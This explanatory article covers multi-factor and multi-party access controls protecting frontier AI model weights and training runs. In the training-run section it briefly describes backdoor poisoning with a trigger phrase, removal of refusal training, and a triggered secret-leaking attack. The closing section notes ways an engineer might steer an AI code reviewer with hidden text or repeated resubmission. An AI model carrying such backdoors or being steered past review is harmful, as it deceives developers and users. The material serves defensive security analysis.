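# Multi-party and multi-factor access controls for frontier model weights and training runs

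## What the controls protect and how they are described

Multi-factor and multi-party access controls are rules about who can reach a sensitive system and what they can do there. A multi-factor control requires one person to give more than one kind of proof of identity, such as a PIN and a physical security key. A multi-party control requires at least two people to agree before an action is taken. Banks used multi-party control for their vaults, and nuclear missile crews worked under it, long before AI companies existed. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable models of their time, have reason to apply both kinds of control to their model weights and to the training runs that produce them.

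### Weights, and what a copy is worth

A model's weights are the numbers set by training that determine its output for any given input. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage and hold the results of almost all the expensive work of building it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights pays none of this, but needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations, which the structure of the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), so the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices are old, but the gap between training and running costs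 explains why the weights are worth stealing.

Most users never have access to the weights. They pay to send requests to a model running on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can filter requests, keep a log, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer, who then has none of these controls. Many safeguards are also built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that stolen weights pose similar risks to weights that a developer has chosen to publish, except that stolen weights may come with no precautions at all and be held by someone with no reputation or business to lose. The developer also has no way to recall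 stolen weights.

The two kinds of access overlap somewhat. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes model extraction and distillation, which use a model's answers to reconstruct or imitate it, and no approval rule on the weights file stops a thief who uses the ordinary interface. Inside the company, most work requires running the model but not having a readable copy of it, so RAND recommends that authorised staff go through a narrow software interface that makes copying hard. "Access to the weights" can therefore mean permission to run them or permission to read and move them, and an employee who may only run them will find it much harder to leave with a copy.

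It is hard to say how often model weights have been stolen. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These findings are compatible because a leak need not be a theft. The lack of confirmed public cases offers little reassurance, however, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

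Access controls on weights also leave a developer's ideas mostly unprotected. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, contrasts stolen weights with stolen training methods. Stolen weights give the thief a working capability immediately, with no further research. A stolen training method is useless until someone with computing power, data and engineers applies it, but it can then improve one model after another. A method may also be short enough to pass on in conversation, which requiring two people to approve access to a file does little to prevent. Developers can more easily restrict access to weights because they are stored as a file of several terabytes in a few known places.

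### Training runs, and harm without theft

A training run is one execution of code, data and settings on a computing cluster that produces or changes model weights. It may build a model from scratch over months or adjust an existing one in an afternoon. A person who can start or change a run can do damage without stealing anything. For example, an engineer could add documents to the training data that train the model to behave differently when a certain phrase appears in its input, or remove the stage that trains it to refuse dangerous requests. If nobody notices, the developer will deliver the altered model to its customers.

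Computer security has distinguished these harms for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder divided violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use, and noted that an intruder can modify information without seeing it. Controls on copying the weights therefore do not prevent tampering with the training data, and vice versa. Approvers also have to make different judgments in each case. Before releasing a copy of the weights, an approver must decide whether the recipient should have it, whereas approving a change to a training run requires understanding the code well enough to judge whether the change does what its author claims.

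RAND studied the theft of weights and expressly excluded the integrity of models, including the poisoning of training data. Some of its measures help with both problems, such as frequently comparing systems against a known good configuration. But a developer that meets one of RAND's levels has met a benchmark for protection against theft, which does not measure resistance to tampering.

Tampering can also lead to theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list an attack in which an adversary poisons the training data so that the deployed model later reveals the developer's secrets when triggered. They report that security staff at frontier companies are increasingly worried about this, but they do not claim that it has happened. If this attack is feasible, a developer that protects its files but neglects its training runs is still exposed to theft.

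### Two factors, one party

Authentication means checking that someone is who they claim to be, as a login page does. Authorisation means deciding whether an authenticated person or program may do a particular thing, for example by checking a list of the people who may read the weights.

Proof of identity falls into three categories, called factors: knowledge (such as a PIN), possession (such as a security key, a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). An authenticator is the specific thing that supplies a factor, such as a particular key or PIN.

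An engineer who logs in with a security key and a PIN has used two factors, but she is still one party. The two factors make it harder to impersonate her, since someone who steals the key still needs the PIN, and someone who tricks her into revealing the PIN still needs the key. If she decides to copy the weights for a competitor, both checks will correctly let her through, because they only establish her identity. Adding a fingerprint reader as a third factor would not stop her either. She would face a different kind of obstacle only if a colleague also had to approve the request.

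A two-person rule, also called "two-party control" or "dual authorisation", requires two authorised people to take part before an action can happen. The general form is a quorum, written M-of-N. A 3-of-5 quorum requires approval from three of five possible approvers. Separation of duties is looser. It divides a task so that no one person performs all its sensitive steps. One engineer might write the code for a training run and another launch it, without either formally approving the other's work.

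Computers, however, count accounts rather than people. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants permissions, and noted that several individuals may share one. One person may also have several accounts. If an administrator has an everyday account and a privileged one, a system that asks for approvals from two accounts will accept both of hers unless it is configured to require two different people. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognized that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, and called this the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer. Such a person is now called an insider, meaning someone whose work for the developer gives them access to its systems or premises.

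### The origin of the two-key idea

The principle behind these controls is called separation of privilege. Its classic statement is in the same 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which credits Roger Needham with seeing its relevance to computers in 1973. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. The nuclear version is stricter. Under the two-person rule in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, at least two vetted people must be present whenever there is authorised access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorised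 step by the other. In American missile silos, the switches for the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both, according to Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018). The rule binds the people who handle the weapons but not the President, who alone has the authority to order their use. AI developers took up the idea openly in 2023, when Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* compared it with two-key vaults and proposed two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models.

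### RAND's attackers and security levels

The controls needed depend on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind an operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the category with the same number. Each category includes the abilities of those below it, and each level includes the measures of those below it. The right-hand column of the table lists selected measures related to access. The full benchmarks also cover premises, software, suppliers and many other areas.

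| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of the operation | Access measures that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor authentication; the fewest permissions each job needs |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, no prior access | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions; a log of those actions |
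| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources and real access | Multi-party authorisation; an insider-threat programme; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
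| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

In the table, multi-factor authentication appears at the lowest level as ordinary good practice, while approval by a second party appears only at SL3, the first level that takes insiders into account. RAND says that SL2 leaves insiders out and that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. OC3 is an awkward category because it combines disgruntled researchers with criminal gangs, which have little in common. RAND grouped them because a robust defence costs about as much against either, but conceded that the measures only partly overlap. A developer could therefore have made substantial progress towards SL3 protection against outside hackers but very little against its own staff.

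The levels are based on informed judgement, not test results. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and drew the benchmarks from their views and the published literature. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, with one-way data links among their components, but a design does not show that SL5 can be achieved in practice.

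A high level of protection on one route does not make up for a gap on another. An elaborate approval process in front of the main store of weights achieves little if a second, less guarded copy sits elsewhere on the network, and RAND gives this as an example of an independent path to the same prize. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to tell them apart from a parallel set for algorithmic insights. The older labels remain the simpler ones for weights.)

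### One actor behind several checks

From SL3 upwards, the benchmarks count only independent layers, meaning loosely that beating one makes it no easier to beat the next. It is easy to add checks without making them independent. Suppose a request to read the weights needs an engineer's key and PIN, and then a colleague's approval with his own key and PIN. That makes four authenticators and two people. If one administrator can issue replacement keys and reset PINs for both of them, she can supply all four authenticators herself, even though a stranger would still face all four checks.

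In security analysis, the administrator is a controller, meaning a person, company or system that can use, replace or reset an authenticator or an approval, regardless of who nominally holds it. Controllers need not be employees. Many developers depend on vendors, which are outside companies that supply or run part of the system. One vendor may operate the identity provider, the service that enrols authenticators, checks logins and confirms users' identities to other systems. If that service confirms the identities of both the requester and the approver, the vendor may be in the same position as the administrator.

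The number of obstacles that a set of checks presents depends on the actor, because one actor may control more than one check. A count of factors or signatures therefore reveals little about how well the checks would stop a particular actor. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate how to investigate this with a user named O'Hara and a file X. Learning whether O'Hara can reach the file requires checking whether he is on the list of permitted readers, whether he can change that list, whether he can change who may change it, and so on up. For a developer's weights, the list of readers is usually easy to inspect. It is harder to find out who can add an approver, who can reissue an approver's key, and whether they are the same person.

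## Knowledge, possession and inherence: what each factor proves

A login check establishes that someone controls the right authenticators. The system infers from this that she is the right person, which is a sound inference only while nobody else can supply the same proof. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) detailed rules for federal agencies, and companies may choose to adopt them. According to the guidelines, a successful login gives reasonable assurance that the person using an account today is the one who used it before.

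### How each factor fails

An attacker can guess a PIN or password, watch the owner type it, find it written down, install software that records keystrokes, or ask the owner for it. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of an employee who tells her password to an officemate who claims to need it for her boss. She still knows the password, so she may not realise that she has lost control of it.

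A possession factor fails when a thief takes the object, when its owner lends it, or when an attacker copies the secret inside it. The risk of copying varies widely because possession factors include both sealed hardware keys and phone apps that display codes. An owner will probably notice a missing key, but she may not notice that someone has copied its secret, because she still has the key.

An inherence factor such as a fingerprint fails when the scanner accepts a replica or matches one person's finger to another person's record. Body features are harder to lend than objects, but they are also hard to replace, since an employee cannot change a fingerprint the way they can change a PIN.

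Requiring two factors helps most when each must be defeated by a different kind of attack, as with a security key and its PIN. But a caller posing as the company's help desk can ask for a password and a one-time code in the same conversation, so the second factor adds little work for the attacker.

### A login with a security key

FIDO2 is a set of open specifications for logging in with a cryptographic key, and it is a common basis for physical security keys. (According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key.) Suppose an engineer uses a FIDO2 key to log in to her company's identity provider. The process has five steps:

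1. She enrols the key. The device generates two mathematically linked numbers for this site: a private key, which stays inside the device, and a public key, which the identity provider stores with her account. The public key can verify a signature made with the private key but cannot produce one.
2. When she later logs in, the identity provider sends a challenge, which is a random number of at least 64 bits that it has not used before.
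3. Her browser passes the challenge to the device with the domain name of the site that sent it. The device selects the private key that belongs to that domain.
4. She unlocks the device with a PIN or a fingerprint. The device checks this itself, and neither the PIN nor the fingerprint goes to the identity provider.
5. The device signs the challenge with the private key. The identity provider verifies the signature with the public key and lets her in.

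The third step defeats phishing, in which an attacker lures someone to a false login page. If the engineer used one-time codes, she could type one into the false page, and the attacker could relay it to the real site before it expired. With FIDO2, the browser reports the false page's domain name, and the device has no private key for that domain, so the login fails even if the engineer does not notice the wrong address. Temoshok and colleagues count a method as phishing-resistant only if its protection does not depend on the user's vigilance, which excludes any method where the user types in a code by hand.

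A stricter method, called channel binding, ties the signature to a single encrypted connection. It works even against an attacker who has fraudulently obtained a security certificate for the real site's name. US government employees' smart cards use this method.

FIDO2 also limits the damage from a breach of the identity provider, because the public keys stored there can't be used to log in. Replaying an old signature doesn't work either, since each login requires signing a new challenge.

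The protocol offers less protection when the attacker has already compromised the engineer's laptop. Malicious software can pass a remote attacker's requests to the connected key, although many keys require a touch for each login, which makes this harder to hide. The attacker can also wait until she has logged in and steal the session secret, the temporary credential that keeps her logged in. He can then take over her session without the key or PIN.

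### One device that checks two factors

Temoshok and colleagues count a security key with a PIN as a multi-factor authenticator, even though it is a single object. This makes sense against a thief, because they require the key to stop working after at most ten wrong PINs in a row. That gives a thief a one in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN and a one in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit one. The chance is higher if the owner chose a common PIN such as 123456, so they recommend blocking common choices.

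The identity provider receives only one signature, sometimes with a flag showing whether the device checked a PIN or fingerprint. If the flag shows no check, the guidelines treat the login as single-factor. If it shows a check, the identity provider has to trust that the device made one. When an employee enrols a key, the company can ask for an attestation, which is a signed statement of the device's make and features. But someone who controlled the manufacture of the device might be able to falsify both the PIN check and the attestation.

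Alternatively, the identity provider can check a password itself and use the security key only to prove possession. This puts the two checks in different places, but creates a central store of password data that attackers could steal. The guidelines allow both arrangements, even at their highest level.

### A passkey in a cloud account

A passkey is a FIDO2 credential that people often keep on a phone or laptop instead of a dedicated security key. Many passkeys are synced, which means a cloud service copies the private key to the owner's other devices. A synced passkey still resists phishing, because the domain check is the same. But anyone who can get into the cloud account and load the private key onto a new device has the possession factor, even if they have never been near the owner's phone.

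Temoshok and colleagues accept synced keys only if the cloud service stores them in encrypted form and protects access to them with multi-factor authentication. The service should also encrypt them with a secret that the user controls. For federal staff, the agency must also manage the cloud accounts and use device controls to stop keys from syncing to unauthorised devices. A developer that let employees keep synced passkeys in personal accounts would have neither protection. It would rely on each employee's cloud provider to verify anyone who tried to recover the account by claiming to have lost a phone.

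### One-time codes at Retool

A one-time code app holds a secret number, and the server holds a copy. Both the app and the server calculate the current code from the secret and the time, so a correct code is evidence that the user has the phone. In April 2023, Google added a feature to its Authenticator app that copied these secrets to the user's Google account. A breach at the software company Retool four months later showed that this copying can weaken a possession factor.

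The attacker texted Retool employees while the company was moving its logins to Okta, an identity provider, and the timing made the messages plausible. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, one employee disclosed a one-time code. With that code and the employee's credentials, the attacker linked his own device to the employee's Okta account and got into the employee's Google account. The synced secrets stored there gave him further codes. Retool used one-time codes for Google, Okta, its private network and the internal copies of its product. The Hacker News' *SMS-Based Phishing Attack* (2023) reports that the attacker compromised the accounts of 27 cloud customers. It quotes Retool's head of engineering, Snir Kodesh, as saying that the multi-factor authentication the company had set up had "silently (to administrators) become single-factor-authentication".

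Retool complained that the app's suggested set-up saved codes to the cloud by default and that administrators could not turn this off for the whole company. Google replied, in a statement carried by TechTarget, that users could choose to keep their codes on the device. Both statements can be true, because a setting that each employee controls may not be one the company can enforce.

Retool also had a reason to emphasise Google's part, since the breach began when an employee gave a code to an attacker. A FIDO2 key would probably have stopped the attack there, because the employee would have had no code to give. Syncing made the breach worse, because control of a Google account was enough to obtain the possession factor for other systems. Temoshok and colleagues call it essential to prevent this kind of access, in which someone uses one factor to obtain an authenticator of a different factor.

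### Assurance levels and keys that cannot leave

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sorts logins into three grades, AAL1 to AAL3. The grades cover only the login and have no fixed mapping to RAND's five security levels.

| Level | Proof required | Phishing resistance | Can the private key be copied off the device? | Longest session before a new login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor | Not required | Yes | 30 days (recommended) |
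| AAL2 | Two factors | The organisation must offer it as an option | Yes | 24 hours (recommended) |
| AAL3 | Two factors, including a cryptographic key | Required | No | 12 hours (required) |

AAL3 bans copyable keys because a possession factor should prove that someone holds a particular object. If software can copy a private key, a valid signature shows only that someone has a copy, and the owner cannot tell how many copies exist. Protected hardware generates a non-exportable key, stores it and signs with it, and software on the laptop cannot read it. Unless the chip has a flaw that lets an attacker extract the key, the attacker has to take the object that contains it, and the owner can then report the loss and have the key disabled. The ban excludes synced passkeys from AAL3, however well the cloud service protects them.

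If a hardware key is lost, its private key cannot be recovered. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that organisations encourage users to keep at least two separate means of authentication. An engineer might enrol a second hardware key and leave it in a safe. Each hardware key has its own private key, so the identity provider can disable one without affecting the other.

### Why a fingerprint is not enough

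NIST accepts a biometric for authentication only in combination with a physical object, partly because body features are not secrets. People leave fingerprints on the things they touch, and anyone with a camera can photograph a face. Methods for revoking a stolen biometric exist, but few systems offer them.

Another reason is that biometric matching is probabilistic. A PIN is either right or wrong, whereas a fingerprint reader measures how closely a finger resembles a stored record and accepts anything above a threshold. Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better, but that rate applies to a stranger who tries his own finger without imitating the owner's. For deliberate attacks with replicas, they recommend that testing show an acceptance rate below 7%, so a fingerprint reader could meet both figures and still accept one fake in 15.

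The same rules forbid voice matching and require a non-biometric alternative for every user. They also recommend comparing biometrics on the user's own device rather than on a central server, because an attack on a central server could affect many people at once. A security key unlocked by fingerprint follows this recommendation, and an attacker would need both the key and a replica of the finger.

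The NIST guidelines do not cover doors. A badge and PIN are far easier to lend than a fingerprint, so adding a fingerprint reader makes it harder for an employee to let someone else use their access. The reader does not detect how many people walk through once the door has opened. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, addresses both problems at the entrances to the hardened areas that would house a developer's most sensitive systems. It calls for a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication, and sensors that detect a second person following the first. The draft does not specify which factors the vestibule should use, and it proposes requirements for future facilities rather than describing existing ones.

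### What the measurements cover

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated that multi-factor authentication reduced the compromise rate by 99.22%, from 1.0071% to 0.0079%, for accounts that organisations held with Microsoft's identity service. They began with accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of sessions and found 15,195 compromised accounts without multi-factor authentication and 1,525 with it. Such reviews catch only a small share of all compromises, so the researchers estimated that share from random samples of accounts and scaled up the counts to calculate the two rates.

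The scaling has a large effect on the result. The two rates imply about 700 million accounts without multi-factor authentication and 750 million with it, so the reviewed cases alone would suggest a reduction of about 91%. The rest of the reduction comes from the estimate that reviewers had caught a much smaller share of the compromises among unprotected accounts. The comparison was also not randomised, and organisations that turn on multi-factor authentication may be more careful in other ways, which would make it look more effective than it is. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells the service.

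A second part of the study avoids the scaling problem. Meyer and colleagues examined 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords and found 7,861 that had multi-factor authentication and that attackers had demonstrably tried to enter with the password. The extra factor stopped 98.56% of these attacks, so about 113 succeeded. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1%. The breakdown omits hardware security keys, which should do better against phishing.

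These averages come mostly from attacks by people with many possible victims. A 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, which Meyer and colleagues cite, found that login challenges and multi-factor authentication stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. Someone who wants a particular developer's weights is a targeted attacker, so the 76% figure is the most relevant, although it is old and covers several methods of varying strength.

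None of these percentages applies to an insider who uses her own account. Both studies count only break-ins to other people's accounts as failures, so they would not count an engineer who logged in normally and copied the weights. She could also lend an accomplice her key and share the PIN. Temoshok and colleagues state that their assurance levels are not intended to protect against deliberate sharing, and that when users collude with attackers "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective".

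An insider who wants to use a colleague's account needs the colleague's authenticators, just as an outsider would. Multi-factor authentication helps, though probably less than the Microsoft figures suggest. The attackers in that study mostly worked remotely with passwords, whereas she may sit close enough to watch her colleague type a PIN and to take his security key when he goes to lunch. If this is too difficult, she has to use her own account. The access log will then identify her, which may deter her or help investigators afterwards.

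## What a second person adds

A second person can stop an engineer from copying the weights through her own account, but only if the developer gives that person something to watch or decide. The phrase "two-person rule" covers at least four arrangements, which stop different kinds of wrongdoing.

| Arrangement | Example at an AI developer | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people present | Two technicians enter a machine room together and watch each other work | Theft of a drive; tampering with hardware | Remote access |
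| Two people approving one action | A colleague approves an engineer's request to read the weights | A request from a lone insider, or from an outsider with a stolen account | Misuse of the access after approval |
| Separation of duties | One engineer can read the weights, and another maintains the access log | One person both committing a wrong and hiding it | A harmful step that the next person carries out without examining it |
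| M-of-N quorum | Any three of five custodians can release an encryption key | Action by fewer than three custodians | Three custodians who conspire |

A second person can be present for as long as the work lasts, whereas an approval is given at one moment. If a colleague approves an engineer's request to read the weights for two hours to fix a fault, she might do so unobserved. A developer can require both presence and approval. Thiergart and colleagues ask for pairs of people in the hardened areas and for dual authorisation of critical operations on the most sensitive models.

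Separation of duties doesn't require anyone to judge another person's work. An engineer who can read the weights but cannot edit the access log leaves a record that someone else controls, even if that person never looks at her requests. The weakness is that a harmful change can pass from one person to the next while each does only their own part.

A 3-of-5 quorum lets work continue while two custodians are away. But the same flexibility weakens each refusal, because blocking a request in an M-of-N quorum takes N − M + 1 refusals, which is three for 3-of-5 and nine for 2-of-10. One sceptic in a 2-of-10 quorum can't stop a request unless the system treats any refusal as final or at least shows it to the next person the requester asks.

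### When an approval is a judgement

A click on "approve" shows only that someone using the second account clicked. To make a real judgement, the approver needs to know which files the requester wants, what he will do with them, where the data will go and how long he needs access. A request that reads "storage access, debugging" leaves out most of this. The system should supply as much of this information as possible, because a dishonest requester will write a harmless-sounding description. The approver also needs enough technical knowledge to notice when the stated reason does not fit the access. The Defense Department's nuclear rule requires the same knowledge of both people.

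Approvers must also be able to refuse requests without fear of harming their careers. An approver who reports to the requester may worry about her next promotion, and one on the same team may share the deadline the request is meant to meet. A developer can reduce this pressure by choosing approvers from another part of the company and treating refusals as a normal part of their job. If an approver has refused nothing in a year, every request may have been sound, or she may have stopped evaluating them.

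Approvers also need enough time to review requests. Someone who receives 60 requests a day and spends five minutes on each will spend five hours a day on approvals. If approving is a side duty, she will probably spend a few seconds on each request. Cutting the number of requests, for example by letting more staff run a model without reading its weights, may improve approvals more than telling approvers to be careful.

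The approver should also be able to check a request without relying on the requester. If she can't read the code for a training run and has to ask its author what it does, her approval adds little to the author's word.

### Bribing two officials instead of one

Anti-corruption bodies recommend two-person approval under the name "four-eyes principle". Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich. In the basic version, one participant played a briber and another played an official, although the instructions avoided any mention of corruption. The same pair played ten rounds, each with up to three steps:

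1. The briber offered the official between 0 and 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the offer.
2. The official accepted or rejected it.
3. An official who accepted could do the briber a favour or keep the money and do nothing. The favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost "the public" 24. The public was either a group of other participants or a medical charity.

An official who cared only about the current round would keep the bribe and do nothing in return, but granting a favour could bring more bribes later. Officials acting alone completed a corrupt deal in 25% of cases.

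Schickora then had two officials decide together, and gave each the full tripled bribe so that their incentives matched those of a single official. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. Without an agreement, the deal failed, so each official had a veto. 47% of the deals went through, compared with the roughly 6% that would have if each official had independently agreed to a quarter of them. When the officials had to split the bribe, 42% went through.

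Their choices suggest why. In the version with full bribes, the officials initially disagreed about the favour in 32% of cases. The objector could have blocked the deal by holding out, but 73% of these disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. Of the 132 statements that Schickora classified, 56% argued for ways to get more money out of the briber, and only 12% mentioned harm to others. Only 28 pairs of officials took part, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between pairs and single officials is unlikely to be due to chance.

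Later experiments gave mixed results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both in offering and in taking bribes. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle only to the briber's side. It made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when participants played repeatedly.

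### Pairs who lie together

A simpler experiment had no briber. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, asked one person to roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported. If the two reports matched, each person received that number in euros. Honest pairs would match in 16.7% of rounds. In the main version, 20 pairs played 20 rounds each and reported matches in 81.5% of them. Another 36 people played both roles alone and reported matches in 55%. People lied often when alone, but more often with a partner who shared the gain.

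The share of matches fell sharply, to about 42%, when Weisel and Shalvi paid the second player a fixed €1 a round. This supports choosing approvers who gain nothing from the request, although 42% is still two and a half times the honest rate. Dishonesty also seemed to spread within pairs. In the main version, five first players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 partners did so. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results.

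### From games to engineers

These games leave out much of what restrains an engineer. The players were anonymous or rolled their dice in private, nobody could punish them, and they were playing for a few euros a round. An approver at an AI developer leaves her name on the record and could lose her job or go to prison for helping to steal weights. Even in the laboratory, bribery fell significantly when Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) added a small chance that corrupt pairs would have to leave without pay, although players tended to underestimate that chance.

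In 2021, Leib, Köbis and colleagues, in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants across many such experiments. *Collaborative Dishonesty* reports less joint lying in field studies than in laboratories, and less when the lies harmed a third party. Both findings suggest that engineers guarding a dangerous model would behave better than the players did. The same review found more dishonesty when the financial incentives were high, which points the other way, because a stolen frontier model could be worth far more than any laboratory prize. (Weisel and Shalvi found no effect from doubling the payments, but even the doubled sums were small.)

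The games also begin with two people who both see an opportunity and can both profit from it. An outsider using an engineer's stolen account shares no such opportunity with the approver, and neither does an honest engineer who has asked for the wrong files. In those cases the approver only has to notice the problem, and none of these experiments tested whether people do. Their results concern collusion, which may be more likely than individual rates of dishonesty imply. If one employee in 100 would help to steal weights, the share of pairs who would do it is one in 10,000 only if the two people decide separately, and Schickora's officials did not.

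### How a second approver can reduce security

Adding a second approver can make review worse, because people often take less care when they know that someone else is also checking. In a hypothetical example, a single approver who knows that nobody else will look catches 90% of bad requests. The developer adds a second approver, both relax, and each now catches 60%. If their mistakes are independent, a bad request gets past both of them 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair catches 84%, less than the single approver did. Each would have to catch more than about 68% for the pair to do better. If the second approver simply follows the first, the pair catches only 60%.

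Adding approvers has other drawbacks. Each new approver has an account that an outsider could steal, and may also have access to what the approvals protect. Managers who trust the approval step may let more people make requests, or spend less on monitoring what people do once they have access.

A defender of two-person control can reply that these problems come from poor design. The developer can hide the first approver's decision until the second has recorded hers, and deny approvers access to the weights. It can ask one approver whether the requester needs the files and the other whether the proposed method is safe. It can also occasionally insert fake requests with a known fault and count how many each approver catches.

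Schickora's figures give some support to hiding the first decision. In the version with full bribes, both officials initially chose the corrupt favour in only 24% of cases. If those first choices had been final, pairs would have been about as corrupt as single officials instead of almost twice as corrupt, though they might have chosen differently had they known they would get no second chance. Separate decisions can therefore prevent the extra corruption, but they don't guarantee that pairs will be less corrupt than single officials.

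### Two-person access at the NSA

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked classified documents in 2013. According to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), the agency responded with 40 measures against insiders, which it called "Secure-the-Net". One required two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. The NSA's director wanted all 40 in place by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34.

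The Defense Department's Inspector General then examined seven of the measures that it considered especially important, and published its findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors visited four sites and concluded that the NSA had only partly implemented two-person access. Staff followed consistent procedures for authorising entry to the rooms, but at three sites the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment inside. They also found that the NSA had no guidance on key management and did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment in the rooms.

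A two-person rule at the door ensures that nobody enters alone. Once inside, either person can reach into an open rack unless the other is watching. Locked racks would have been a further obstacle if the NSA had also controlled who held the keys. The department has released only a heavily redacted version of the audit, so it remains unclear how the two-person entry procedure worked.

The NSA also had trouble with approvals. It wanted to reduce the number of privileged users, who have more access than ordinary work requires, but it did not know how many it had. It revoked some users' privileged access and made them reapply with a justification. The DoD Inspector General found that the total number of privileged users then rose steadily. Requiring approval evidently did not keep the number down, perhaps because each request can look reasonable by itself. The auditors recommended procedures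 to make approvers apply consistent standards based on what the agency's work required.

The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after the leaks, that no single measure could remove the threat, and that its progress was "a good news story". The first two points are fair. The DoD Inspector General's audit checked whether the controls were in place, and did not report that anyone had got past them to steal data. But it found that the NSA had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly finished. AI developers' statements that they use two-party control deserve the same scrutiny, since a company may sincerely describe a control as finished without having checked whether it works in practice.

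### AI systems as the second party

Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for a program to hold one of the keys to a two-key lock, so the principle does not rule out an AI system as the second party. Developers already use AI in steps close to approval. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service through which staff request access. An employee searches for the resource she needs, and GPT-4 suggests roles that would let her use it. This is meant to direct her to a narrow role instead of a broad one that would also open other systems. Humans check for wrong suggestions when she makes the request, and again at the approval stage if the role requires approval from several people. GPT-4 advises in this process but does not serve as the second party.

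In 2025, Anthropic said it was using its model Claude to "augment" the review of routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up the review of minor updates to changes that reviewers had already approved. This description doesn't make clear whether a person still approves every change. If Claude's approval can ever replace a colleague's, Anthropic is treating Claude as a second party.

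An AI reviewer meets some of the conditions for a real judgement better than a person does. It can read every line of a long change at any hour, and it doesn't risk a promotion by refusing. Its weakness is that it may not be independent of the engineer who wants the change. She may be able to edit the reviewer's instructions, hide text in the code that steers its answer, or resubmit the same change until one run of the model passes it. If she wrote the code with the same model, the reviewer may miss a fault the model introduced. Human approvers also have different blind spots, while a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy.

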